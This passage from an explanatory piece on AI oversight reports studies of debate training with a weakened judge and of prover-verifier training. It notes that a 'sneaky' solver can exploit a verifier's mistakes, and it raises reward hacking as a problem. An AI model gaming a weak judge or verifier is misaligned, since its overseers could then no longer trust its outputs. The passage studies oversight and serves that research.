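A debate can give a weak judge similar help during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that, with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the answerer reply to its critic raised accuracy nearly to the level that a normal judge achieved without the reply. The weakened judge's verdicts were still less reliable than a normal judge's from the start, and they deteriorated at about the same rate during training. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that replies added nothing when they used debate without training the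 models.

Kirchner and colleagues' method also depends on the size of the gap. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak model whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the solver didn't work either, possibly because the solver, in its sneaky role, could then predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Better settings might have fixed both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all. Nobody knows where a human overseeing a superhuman solver would fall on that scale.
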